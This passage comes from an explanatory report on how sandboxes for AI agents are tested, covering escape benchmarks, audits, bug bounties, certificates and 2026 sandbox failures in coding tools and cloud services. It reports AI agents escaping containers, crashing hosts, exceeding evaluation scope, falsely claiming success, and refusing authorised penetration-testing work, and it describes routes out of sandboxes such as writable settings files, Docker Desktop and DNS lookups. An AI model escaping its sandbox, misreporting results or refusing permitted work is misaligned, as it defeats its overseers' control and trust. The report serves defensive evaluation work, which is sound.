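For safety, Rabin and colleagues replaced many of the harmful actions with milder checks. They checked whether code had permission to change a file instead of changing it, and they treated a blocked connection as a sign that a flood of web requests would also fail. They acknowledge that such substitutes don't guarantee the result of the real action. Write permission is good evidence that code can change a file, but weaker evidence about a disk limit, which the operator can confirm only by trying to exceed it.

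The scoring could also make missing software look like a successful defence, because a test counted as "denied" if it didn't return the expected result. The researchers partly addressed this by running the tests on an ordinary research laptop, where all eight kinds of outside contact worked. This showed that the tests could succeed, at least on a machine with the right software.

None of the 51 tests tries to exploit a flaw in gVisor's code or the host's kernel. A perfect score would mean that the configuration blocked these particular actions. An operator can easily repeat the tests after every update, and the results are unlikely to change until somebody changes the software or its settings.

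### An escape benchmark with planted weaknesses

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford and AISI, studied what AI agents do when a sandbox has a real weakness. They built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks that each put an agent in a container with a known type of weakness for which a working attack exists. Four weaknesses are in Kubernetes, eight in the container runtime or its settings, and six in the host's kernel or the way the container is separated from it.

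The container runs inside a virtual machine that acts as the host. The researchers put a secret line of text in a file on the virtual machine, outside the container. An agent that escapes the container can read the secret but is still inside the virtual machine, away from the researchers' own computer. This second barrier is sensible because agents under test can exceed their instructions. OpenAI reports 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of an AISI evaluation that began in July 2026.

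The agent gets a command line, internet access and, in most tasks, administrator privileges inside the container. It is instructed to escape but isn't told what the weakness is. Nobody monitors the container, so the agent doesn't have to avoid detection. An attempt succeeds only if the agent submits the exact secret. The agents' own reports would have been unreliable evidence of success, as DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed to have succeeded in 87% of its failed attempts. The researchers also gave models a working solution to each task to confirm that the task was solvable and that the scoring worked.

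A security expert rated the tasks from 1, for an obvious configuration mistake, to 5, for a flaw that requires deep knowledge of the system to exploit. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and no two ratings of a task differed by more than two points.

In the first round, nine models made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The large models usually escaped at difficulties 1 and 2. At difficulty 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, each succeeding in 14 of 35 attempts (a rate of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of [0.26, 0.56]). No model succeeded at difficulty 4 or 5.

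Some failures may reflect a model's unwillingness more than a lack of skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its attempts, against 50% for the older GPT-5. It gave up before reaching the token limit in 92% of its failures, and nearly half of its attempts included some refusal language, often a request for authorisation. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but they can't identify the cause. Whatever the cause, a sandbox vendor who tested only with GPT-5.2 would have underestimated what a more persistent attacker could do.

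### Why the score describes the attacker

The testers choose the sandbox's flaws in advance and then vary the model, so differences in the score mostly reflect differences between models. A model that succeeds in 90% of attempts would not necessarily escape from 90% of the containers in use. To estimate that share, researchers would also need to know how many of those containers have a weakness the model can exploit. The benchmark provides no estimate for gVisor or Firecracker, because none of its 18 tasks uses either.

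However, the score can support a conclusion about a product when combined with evidence about its settings. One of the easiest tasks uses a container in privileged mode, and the expert expected a professional to escape from it in under ten minutes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona's source code started every container in this mode. A capable agent could therefore probably escape from a default Daytona container, although neither team tried it and Daytona's set-up may differ from the benchmark's in ways that would affect the result.

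Public descriptions of these weaknesses exist, so models may also have learned some of the attacks in training. Such attacks still endanger operators with old software or careless settings, but a model's success with them is weaker evidence about whether it can discover a new flaw in a well-maintained product.

Marchand and colleagues partly separated finding a weakness from using it by repeating the tasks with a hint that revealed the weakness. Hints helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 much more than slightly when they had fewer than 100,000 tokens. With larger budgets, hints roughly doubled Opus's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. So finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty for Opus, while something else usually held GPT-5 back once it had enough tokens to explore.

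### Four unintended routes

While developing the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended routes to the secret. Two used default login details in the software that ran the virtual machines. The other two used kernel flaws that the researchers had not planted. To plant a particular flaw, they had installed an old kernel, which also contained other known flaws. In one case, Opus 4.5 had the tools for the intended attack but recognised the kernel's version and chose another flaw.

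The default logins had nothing to do with the strength of the container, but an automatic score would have credited the agent with defeating it because the secret was correct. A correct secret proves that the agent reached it, but testers must read the record of the attempt to learn how. Marchand and colleagues read the records, closed the four routes, and kept checking successful attempts for others.

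Their response suited a benchmark, which is meant to measure particular skills. A vendor testing a product should treat an unintended route as a finding if it also exists in production, because customers don't care whether the testers anticipated it. Test equipment can also introduce weaknesses that are absent from production, so the vendor should compare the test system with a production host before blaming the product.

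A negative result can also be misleading if the testers removed a service to block unintended routes but customers' systems still have it, because the test didn't cover that service. The test report should list every component the testers removed or changed.

### How the negative result expired

AISI published its account of the benchmark on 23 March 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 15 days later. Marchand and colleagues tested Mythos Preview and other new models, this time with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on every task, including the five at difficulties 4 and 5 that no earlier model had completed.

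Each new model made 90 attempts. Many of the failures were attempts in which the agent had broken its own sandbox and could no longer run commands:

| Model | Failed attempts | Failures with a broken sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Mythos Preview therefore succeeded in 76 of its 90 attempts (84%) and broke the sandbox in the other 14. On the harder tasks, average success rates levelled off as the models used more tokens. Marchand and colleagues caution that this may not mark the limit of the models' abilities, because the crashes caused much of it.

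They count a crash as a failed attack, since in a real deployment it would alert the operator and end the agent's access. This makes sense if the attacker wants to read a secret. But for a company with several customers on one host, some of the crashes would themselves be security failures. Across the new models, 18 crashes made the whole virtual machine unresponsive. The virtual machine stood in for the host, so the same crash on a shared host would have interrupted every customer's work.

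The first round also shows how a statistical bound can mislead. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had no successes in about 25 attempts each at difficulties 4 and 5, so the 3/n rule would put each model's success rate below about 12%. Mythos Preview succeeded at least once in five attempts on each of those tasks, a rate of at least 20%. Both figures can be right because the bound applied only to the first round's models and budget.

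The second round used better models and 40 times as many tokens, so we can't attribute all of the difference between the rounds to the models. In the first round, a larger budget alone raised the success rate, and each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of percentage points. This is an average over many tasks. On a single task, a model may fail with every small budget and then succeed once it has enough tokens to complete all the steps.

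On some tasks, successful attempts used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that an attempt needs a certain minimum and that running many shorter ones would achieve little. On others, successful attempts ranged from short to very long, so repeated attempts could be a better use of the same budget. A test that allows only long attempts, or only repeated shorter ones, may miss escapes that the other approach would find. Many first-round attempts cost around a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try both.

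Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a similar finding from another AISI experiment, in which models attacked a simulated company network. The models' progress increased with the token budget without levelling off, and the best run completed 22 of 32 steps with 100 million tokens. AISI concludes from its benchmark that evaluators need to keep testing how well agents can break out of sandboxes.

A negative result from an attack test therefore holds only for the attacker, budget and date tested. It can become outdated even if nobody changes the sandbox, because an attacker with a stronger model or a larger budget may succeed. By contrast, the results of SandboxEval's tests of simple restrictions mostly become outdated when the sandbox changes.

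### Searching for unknown weaknesses

Testing for unknown weaknesses requires a sandbox without planted ones. GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped three times from an ordinary virtual machine in Trail of Bits' August 2026 test. When it attacked Firecracker, it crashed the host but did not escape.

Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, introduced the result with "It won't work". InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) concluded instead that virtual machines and operating systems need better maintenance. Maintenance would have helped, but it can't be enough on its own, because the model's last escape relied partly on flaws that nobody had reported.

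The Firecracker result supports a second remedy, leaving out features an attacker could use, as Firecracker's designers did. But the result came from one agent with limited time, and Trail of Bits acknowledged that the agent might have escaped given more time. The crash would also have been serious on a host shared by several customers.

Less than six weeks later, Vercel, which runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, confirmed a previously unknown flaw in KVM. Antipov (2026), in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*, reported that a researcher had used the flaw to escape from Vercel's sandbox to the host. Vercel had not yet said which versions of KVM were affected, so it isn't clear whether the machine in the August test had the flaw. The escape is still a strong reason not to cite the August result as evidence that nobody can escape Firecracker.

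AI models have also found previously unknown flaws in other software that sandboxes depend on. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Together, they could defeat a barrier that confines damage to part of V8's memory. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated run that confirmed 948 Linux kernel flaws through which an ordinary user could gain greater privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw.

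Not all 948 flaws would let code escape from a container, because a system-call filter or another restriction may block access to the faulty code. The run also produced a patch for each flaw, so the same methods can improve maintenance. Operators benefit only if kernel developers accept the patches and operators install them before an attacker finds the same flaws.

### Reporting a test with an AI agent

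A vendor of Firecracker sandboxes could truthfully advertise that "no AI agent has escaped our product" even if it had tested only one weak model for five minutes, or if the model had refused to try.

A vendor can make a test with an AI agent more informative by first planting a weakness in a copy of the product. If the agent can't find and use it, its failure against the real product is poor evidence of security. The planted weakness should be new, because otherwise the agent may reproduce a published attack from its training data. It should also be about as hard to find and use as a flaw the product could plausibly have. Success on the copy shows that the agent attempts attacks and has suitable tools, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent would find a real flaw.

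Suppose the agent uses the planted weakness in 17 of 20 attempts and then fails in all 60 attempts against the real product. The vendor could report:

In November 2026, one model tried 60 times to read a marker file on a host running release 3.2 with default settings. It had the product's source code, full control of the microVM and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. All 60 attempts failed. On a test copy with a planted weakness, the model exploited the weakness in 17 of 20 attempts.

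The vendor should also publish the number of refusals and crashes, the changes it made to the test system, and any other attempts it left out of the total. If all 60 independent attempts fail, the 3/n rule puts the success rate below about 5%, but only for that model, with those tools and that budget. The vendor would need to repeat the test after a significant change to the product and when a stronger model becomes available to attackers.

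## Penetration tests, audits, bug bounties and certificates

A vendor that tests its own sandbox chooses the attackers, the budget and the results it publishes. Outside assessors can reduce this problem if the vendor gives them enough access, time and freedom to report what they find. There are five main kinds of outside assessment, and a clean result from each supports a different claim.

| Method | What the assessors do | Claim that a clean result can support |
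|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Attack a running system within an agreed scope and time | These testers found no way through this version and configuration in this many days. |
| Code audit | Read the source code, usually with help from scanning tools and fuzzers | These reviewers found no serious flaw in this version of the code. |
| Architecture review | Study documents and interview engineers | The design would meet the stated claims if the vendor built it as described. |
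| Red-team assessment | Pursue a goal, such as one customer's data, by any permitted route | The team did not reach its goal, or staff noticed and stopped it. |
| Bug bounty | Look for flaws that qualify for a reward under published rules | Nobody claimed the reward while the offer was open. |

Each method misses some kinds of problems. A code auditor may notice a mistake that almost never shows up when the program runs, but can't see that a production host is missing a firewall rule. A penetration tester may find the missing rule within minutes. An architecture reviewer may object to a design that puts two customers in one Kubernetes pod, even if the code works as its developers intended. A red team may ignore the sandbox and trick an employee into giving up a password.

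### From scope to publication

In March 2026, eight auditors from the security company 7ASecurity (2026) spent 46 working days on version 6.22.0 of Incus, open-source software that manages containers and virtual machines. Only one of the six parts of the scope covered the isolation of containers and virtual machines, and that part also included images, storage and networking. A customer who cares mainly about escapes should therefore not count all 46 days as testing of that isolation.

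The auditors had the source code, documentation, test accounts and a staging environment (a test copy of the system), which is known as white-box access. Black-box testers start with only what an outsider would know, and grey-box testers get some of the inside information. Docker had the company SRLabs examine its hardened images with grey-box access first and planned a white-box phase afterwards. White-box access usually makes better use of a short test because testers don't have to work out what the vendor could tell them. A real attacker has no deadline and can spend months learning the same things.

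Testers also need rules on which systems they may touch, whether they may risk a crash, and whom to call if something breaks. These rules limit what the test can show. If testers may not cause crashes, for example, their report is poor evidence that one customer can't interrupt another's work. A staging environment lets them take more risks, but its settings may differ from those in production.

Assessors usually rate each flaw by severity. For a 2025 audit of CRI-O, a program that Kubernetes uses to start containers, the German company X41 D-Sec used the common ten-point scale, where 7.0 to 8.9 is "high". The ratings are purely technical and leave out business and financial risks, so customers have to assess those risks themselves (Schloegl, Mayr and colleagues, 2025, *Source Code Audit on CRI-O Runtime*).

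A flaw's rating may also depend on other defences. CNCF's *KubeVirt undergoes OSTIF security audit* (2025) summarises an audit of KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines in Kubernetes. KubeVirt's layers of isolation limited what an attacker could do with most of the flaws, and the auditors took this into account in their ratings. An operator who has turned off some of those layers can't rely on the same ratings.

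Totals are hard to compare between reports because assessors count differently. The KubeVirt summary lists 15 findings "with security impact", including three that the auditors rated only "informational". Schloegl and colleagues wrote two informational notes about CRI-O but recorded a total of zero issues. CNCF's *CRI-O completes second OSTIF audit* (2026) then listed "2 Findings" and "2 Informational". Both entries refer to the same two notes, though a reader could easily add them up to four.

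Incus's developers fixed all 14 vulnerabilities that 7ASecurity found, and the auditors checked each fix, so customers don't have to rely on the developers' word alone. The developers also acted on 14 of 17 hardening suggestions, and the public report gives their reasons for not acting on the other three. The report came out in September, six months after the audit, so anyone relying on it would need to check what has changed since version 6.22.0.

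### NCC Group's review of Nitro

In late 2022, AWS commissioned NCC Group, a British security company, to review the architecture of the Nitro System, the hardware and software on which AWS virtual machines run. The review is a useful early model because AWS stated its claims in advance and the assessors published the limits of their review. Redford (2023) announced the result in *Public Report* on 3 May 2023.

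The review covered seven claims about AWS's staff and administrative tools. For example, AWS claimed that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative tool can reach customers' content, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. NCC's consultants interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer. They also read internal design documents on an AWS system but could not take copies away.

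Redford and Kuan (2023) conclude in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the report, that the architecture fully supports all seven claims. They explain near the start that every statement about how Nitro works refers to its design. This applies even to verdicts that sound absolute, such as the statement that administrative tools cannot access customers' content. The following table compares the report with *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, a summary posted by Liguori, an AWS vice-president.

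| | NCC's report | AWS's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | NCC found no gaps in the design that would undermine AWS's claims. | NCC "affirmed our claims". The summary also quotes NCC's sentence, including "As a matter of design". |
| Subject | The design. NCC cannot attest that the implementation matches it. | The report "validates" statements about "production hosts". |
| Method | Interviews, documents and screen sharing, with no hands-on tests | An "independent architecture review" |
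| Hypervisor | Out of scope | The summary praises the hypervisor's design without mentioning that NCC left it out. |

Liguori's post names the type of review and links to the report, so it is not deceptive. But "validates" is too strong a word for statements about production hosts, because NCC tested none of them. Another AWS statement, in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, begins "This report confirms" and then describes what Nitro does "by design". The word "design" limits the conclusion in NCC's report, but "by design" usually means "on purpose" and makes a claim sound stronger.

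The hypothetical vendor in the first section assumed, without testing, that staff who can log in to its hosts are honest. If the vendor rents machines from AWS, a sandbox customer could use NCC's review to support that assumption, since it is some evidence that AWS's employees cannot log in to the hosts underneath. The review provides no evidence about whether code can escape from a virtual machine, because NCC examined neither the hypervisor nor its firmware. The proofs for the Nitro Isolation Engine do concern that boundary, but AWS built that component after NCC's review, so the review can't support any claim about it.

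NCC warns readers in its own reports not to expect too much. For example, Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) state in a report for Google that using NCC's services "does not guarantee the security of a system".

### Public assessments of sandbox software

Outside assessors have published reports on several programs that run containers or virtual machines, or on parts of them.

| Software | Assessor and year of the work | Scope and effort | Result |
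|---|---|---|---|
| Incus | 7ASecurity, 2026 | Six parts, including isolation; 46 working days | 14 vulnerabilities |
| KubeVirt | Quarkslab, 2025 | The core virtualisation components | 1 high, 7 medium and 4 low findings; 3 informational |
| CRI-O | X41 D-Sec, 2025 | About 60,000 lines of code; 20 person-days | No vulnerabilities; 2 informational notes |
| Rust-VMM | X41 D-Sec, 2023 | 11 components for building virtual machine monitors; 30 person-days | No vulnerabilities; 6 informational notes |
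| runc | Cure53, 2019 | General code quality and a manual code audit | 1 major flaw |

A larger number of findings doesn't mean that the software is worse, because audits use different methods. Kirov and Rolland, two of the KubeVirt auditors, say their team modelled the threats, analysed the code, tested the running software and fuzzed selected parts. The CRI-O team mainly read source code, at an average of 3,000 lines per person-day, so they could easily have missed a flaw that appears only when components interact.

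The review also found no vulnerabilities in CRI-O, but CRI-O relies on runc to create containers, and the version of runc it used had the three escape flaws that Aleksa Sarai revealed in November 2025. Schloegl and colleagues could not establish in the time available whether an attacker could exploit the flaws through CRI-O, so they reported the outdated runc in an informational note. They recommended a prompt update. The reviewed code dates from 24 October, before the flaws became public, so this doesn't show that the developers had ignored a known problem. But anyone who installed that version because the review found no vulnerabilities would still have had a vulnerable version of runc.

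Firecracker uses some Rust-VMM components, so an audit of Rust-VMM likewise covers at most part of Firecracker. In *Code Review of the Rust VMM Project*, Moesl-Canaval and Femmer (2023) considered attacks from a virtual machine on the host and on other virtual machines, and found no flaw with a direct effect on security. They suggested that users also consider an audit of the underlying hypervisor, which for Firecracker is KVM. In *X41 releases the audit report of Rust-VMM* (2023), X41 D-Sec warns that using these components does not necessarily protect products built on them. The audit did not cover Firecracker's jailer, which in 2023 already contained the flaw that AWS fixed in January 2026.

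The runc audit shows why the type of flaw can matter more than the number of flaws. Scavarda Perrin (2020), in *Open Sourcing runc Security Audit*, reports that Cure53 found only one major issue and praised the quality of the code. The flaw came from a general weakness in how runc handled file paths. Sarai was already writing a library to remove the weakness, but it wasn't ready when the audit came out, so the developers applied a temporary fix that did not protect every configuration. The flaws Sarai revealed almost six years later also involved how runc sets up a container's files. Customers reading an audit should therefore ask whether the developers removed the cause of a flaw or only the one example the auditors found.

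There appears to be no public outside audit of gVisor, Firecracker or Kata Containers as a whole, but academic researchers have tested part of Firecracker's security. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* reports how well it protects against known attacks that exploit the inner workings of processors. Firecracker offered little protection against two families of these attacks. One attack threatened programs inside Firecracker's virtual machines but not programs outside them, and AWS's recommended defences did not stop it. Another still worked with the recommended defences in place and simultaneous multithreading switched off. The researchers conclude that AWS "overstates" the security that Firecracker itself provides. These results matter most to vendors that put several customers on one machine, and may differ on newer processors.

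AI sandbox vendors commission penetration tests but tend not to publish them. E2B hires independent testers and shows their report to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Daytona offers a summary on request. Docker pays for yearly tests of a list of products, including Docker Desktop, and shares summaries under a confidentiality agreement. Its agent sandboxes are not named in that list or in the scope of its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, so customers would have to ask whether the tests cover them. In September 2024, Docker disclosed two serious flaws in Docker Desktop, reported by the outside tester Cure53, that could each let an attacker run code.

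### Bounties for escapes

A bug bounty can pay researchers to achieve the exact outcome that worries customers. Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total to researchers who could escape from its sandboxes. The programme was open to the public and was due to run from 18 August to 1 September 2026, or until the money ran out, if that happened sooner.

A bounty for escaping a sandbox by any route can cover flaws that a bounty limited to listed components might exclude, because an escape may depend on software that the vendor didn't write. For example, a researcher got out of Vercel's sandbox through a flaw in KVM. A bounty that covered only Vercel's own code could have excluded that flaw, though the danger to customers would have been the same.

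An unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret, because hundreds of skilled people may have tried, or a few may have given up after an hour each. Two weeks is also a short time for someone who has never studied the product. Researchers who already know of an escape may keep it or sell it elsewhere if the reward is too low. A vendor that cites an unclaimed bounty as evidence should publish the size of the reward, the length of the programme, the number of participants and the reports it rejected, though it still can't know how hard most participants tried.

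The rules for reporting flaws also affect the results. gVisor asks anyone who reports a flaw to include code that demonstrates it and to explain whether it also occurs without gVisor. The developers may ignore reports that don't do this and may block people who repeatedly send them. These rules give the developers more time for real flaws, but they may also discourage a researcher who notices something suspicious and can't spare several days to prove it.

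Some vendors restrict outside testing. According to E2B's *Security and compliance*, its terms forbid probing, scanning or testing the service without written consent. E2B has a reasonable interest in this, since an unannounced test could harm other customers of the shared service, and staff could mistake it for a real break-in. But the rule makes an absence of public findings about the hosted service less informative, because outsiders had less freedom to look. Customers can learn more if E2B agrees to a test, or if they test a self-hosted copy.

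### How much testers differ

Two competent reviewers will often report different flaws in the same system. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

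Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, also found large differences among professionals. They paid ten testers $2,000 each for up to ten hours of active work attacking a university network of about 8,000 machines. Every tester found at least one critical vulnerability, but valid findings per person ranged from 3 to 13.

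Together the ten testers found 49 different vulnerabilities. Most testers found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two testers. If the university had hired just one of the ten, it would have missed at least 36 of the 49. Under the two-team method described earlier, so little overlap also suggests that many flaws remained unfound.

Lin and colleagues gave the same task to several AI agents, including their own system, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among many copies of a model. The better of its two versions made nine valid findings and two false ones, and it ranked second overall on a score that gave more credit for difficult and serious findings. Other agents did worse, and two of them, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and did not refuse. A vendor that reports a test by an AI agent should therefore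 name both the model and the software around it.

People and agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten people found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS, which had trouble with graphical pages, missed it and reported smaller problems with the same software. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the people all gave up on because their browsers would not open its page. One tester noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS could start another copy of itself to follow up each lead immediately.

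The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. It made as many reports as the better version, but only 55% were valid, so somebody had to weed out the rest. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

These results come from one network and too few people for firm statistics. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks rather than ten hours, and the university's staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. A sandbox also has fewer places to look than a network of 8,000 machines, so testers' findings may overlap more. Even so, a vendor that can pay for four weeks of testing may well learn more from two teams with different skills working two weeks each than from one team working all four. One team might specialise in kernels and virtual machines, and the other in networks and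 credentials.

### Who pays, sets the scope and can block publication

Most assessors are paid by the company they assess. A firm that hopes for more work has a reason to word its conclusions gently, though this doesn't make its results dishonest. An outside funder can pay instead, as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency did for the Incus audit. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports Kubernetes and related projects, has invested more than $3 million in security, including audits that it runs with the non-profit OSTIF. According to OSTIF's *2025 CNCF Managed Audit Program Report* (2026), audits of 12 projects in 2024 and 2025 led to more than 40 findings of medium severity or higher.

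Developers can influence an audit's scope even when someone else funds it. Incus's developers asked for their audit, and X41 D-Sec began its work on CRI-O with a meeting to learn about the architecture and discuss which parts mattered for security. Assessors need this help because developers know the system best, but developers can also steer them away from a weak component, either deliberately or because they never considered it a risk. A published list of exclusions lets readers check for this. OSTIF's *Inspektor Gadget audit complete*, about a tool for inspecting Linux machines, lists two components that the auditors left out, including one that checks programs before they run in the kernel.

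The company may also influence what is published. 7ASecurity revised its Incus report after the developers reviewed it. The revision reclassifies one entry as a hardening improvement, marks two others as duplicates and records the developers' reasons for disagreeing on three more. This kind of influence does little harm because readers can see and judge each change. Customers can't do this if a vendor shows them only a summary or chooses which year's report to share.

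In late 2026, two AI companies gave outside evaluators terms that deal with the same conflict, though for assessments of the companies' models and safety practices, not of commercial sandboxes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes employee-like access for six METR staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

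In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. The organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Both sets of terms give the public more information than a confidential penetration test. However, they allow redaction, and a short deletion can remove the one limitation that a reader needs to know. A sandbox vendor could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that the assessors may always publish the scope, exclusions, number of unfixed flaws and overall conclusion. It could also set a date after which it can't delay publication, while still withholding details that would help an attacker.

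### What certificates examine

Sandbox vendors often cite a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence of security. Both concern how a company manages security, and neither requires anyone to try to escape from the company's sandbox.

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls, the rules and procedures meant to keep its service secure. For example, a control might require a second engineer to approve every change to production. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. E2B says its Type II report covers whether they worked throughout a period, and that SOC 2 "does not certify a product". E2B publishes a "bridge letter" to cover the gap between reports, but the letter is weaker evidence than the auditor's report because it comes from E2B itself.

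ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Auditors check that an organisation identifies its risks, chooses measures to deal with them and reviews whether those measures work. The organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and states which of the standard's suggested controls it has left out. A company could meet the standard while knowingly accepting the risk of running customers' code in ordinary containers.

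Common Criteria is different because it examines products. A laboratory evaluates an exact version against a document called a security target, which lists the threats, the product's protections and the assumptions about its surroundings. At higher evaluation levels, evaluators examine the product in more depth and consider more capable attackers. This is much closer to evidence about escapes, but only if the security target lists hostile code inside the sandbox as a threat. The laboratory's vulnerability tests also assume an attacker with limited skill and resources. A certified configuration may disable features that customers use, and a product that changes every few weeks soon differs from the version the laboratory examined.

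Daytona's SOC 2 report illustrates how narrow such evidence can be. An audit firm issued it without reservations on 28 July 2026, for the period from 16 December 2025 to 15 March 2026. The report can't show how well Daytona responded to Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that affected its infrastructure, because the flaw became public on 29 April, after that period ended. Daytona's default use of privileged containers doesn't contradict the auditor's opinion, because a company can carefully review, approve and record every change to a product with a weak design.

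These reports are still worth requesting from vendors. A sandbox in production needs prompt patches, careful control of staff access and people who respond to alarms, and a two-week penetration test reveals little about these practices. Daytona's *Security Exhibit* lists peer review for all code changes and scans that block container images with serious known flaws. Docker states that it removes departing employees' access within 24 hours. For a Type II report, an auditor can sample changes or departures from the past few months and check records to see whether staff followed the rule each time.

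That kind of check could also catch neglected updates. An auditor who asked for records of engine updates would have noticed that Arrakis's engine was outdated, but would have asked only if the operator's list of controls included the engine. Customers who receive a SOC 2 report should therefore read the system description and the list of failed checks as well as the auditor's opinion. They can ask the vendor for anything missing, such as how quickly it installed the latest engine fix on every host.

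## Failures found in products and laboratories

Between March and November 2026, researchers and companies published the 13 failures below, all involving sandboxes for AI agents or for code that agents run. A researcher defeated the isolation between a sandbox and its host in only one of them. The other 12 involved loose rules, permitted network routes, a shared folder, or trusted programs and add-ons.

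### Trusted programs that act on an agent's files

AI coding tools on a developer's own computer generally let the agent write only inside the project's folder. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security describe seven ways around such restrictions. They tested the AI code editor Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

In most of the seven cases, the agent stayed within its folder and wrote a file there. A program outside the sandbox later acted on that file with the user's full permissions. Code editors include many such programs, which find the right version of Python, show recent changes or run routine tasks. The developers of these programs assumed that a person had written and checked the project's settings.

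| Product | General weakness | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An editor extension ran a program that the agent could alter. | Fixed |
| Cursor | The sandbox's rules missed some version-control settings, and an extension acted on them. | Fixed |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a settings file that the agent could write. | Fixed, with a CVE |
| Antigravity | The editor ran tasks from a settings file that the agent could write, even in "Secure Mode". | Google accepted the report but lowered its rating. |
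| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed every action that its rules did not forbid. | Google accepted the report but lowered its rating. |
| Codex | The tool approved a command by its name without checking everything it would do. | Fixed, with a reward for a high-severity flaw |
| Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Docker Desktop, a privileged program outside the sandbox, carried out the agent's requests. | Cursor fixed it; the other two vendors did not treat it as a vulnerability. |

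*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the Docker Desktop finding is fixed only in Cursor, although the series' own summary marks it simply as fixed.

All seven weaknesses undermined the limits on what an agent could do to the developer's computer, which often holds login keys, cloud credentials and the right to publish software. An agent could read and change everything in the user's home folder through Docker Desktop. Instructions planted in a document could steer the agent even if the user requested nothing harmful.

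Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI all deny every action by default and then allow what the agent needs, which is the safer way to write sandbox rules. But these rules restrict only the agent's own process, so testing them would not have exposed the Docker Desktop problem. To find it, a vendor would have had to list every program on the computer that the agent could contact and check what each would do at the agent's request.

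A similar list would have helped with the settings files. For each file the agent can write, the vendor would note which outside programs read it, then insert a harmless marker command and check whether anything runs it. NVIDIA's advice to keep agents from writing to configuration files addresses the same risk. The Antigravity rules were a denylist, and ShellSieve's results had already given reason to distrust denylists.

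Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a related flaw in Docker's own agent sandboxes. Once a developer had approved an add-on kit, the kit could send the developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0. A tester could have looked for it by installing a hostile kit and a marker key, then checking whether the key reached any server other than the one that issued it.

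### A virtual machine with the host's files inside

Anthropic's Claude Cowork could run its agent in a virtual machine on the user's Mac, meant to isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. On 23 July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI announced that they had read files across the Mac from inside this virtual machine, including login keys and cloud credentials. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, they used a Linux kernel flaw to gain full control inside the virtual machine. They could then reach the Mac's entire file system because Cowork gave the virtual machine read and write access to it.

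The attack had the same result for the user as an escape, which is what news reports called it, but it did not need a flaw in the software that separates the virtual machine from the Mac. The product had already shared the files with the virtual machine. Only ordinary permissions inside the virtual machine still protected them, and those permissions depended on the virtual machine's own kernel. Firecracker's designers assume that an attacker may control that kernel. Under the same assumption, a list of Cowork's shared folders would have revealed the problem before anyone knew of the kernel flaw.

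Anthropic responded by making Cowork run in the cloud by default. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls this a partial mitigation, because people who still run Cowork locally have to tighten the settings themselves. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people ran it locally on Macs.

### Network rules with a way through

AgentCore Code Interpreter is an AWS service that runs code for AI agents in Firecracker microVMs. AWS originally said its "Sandbox" network mode provided "complete isolation with no external access". In September 2025 the security company BeyondTrust reported to AWS that code in this mode could still look up public domain names. These lookups can carry data, and BeyondTrust (2026) used them to send information out of the sandbox and receive commands.

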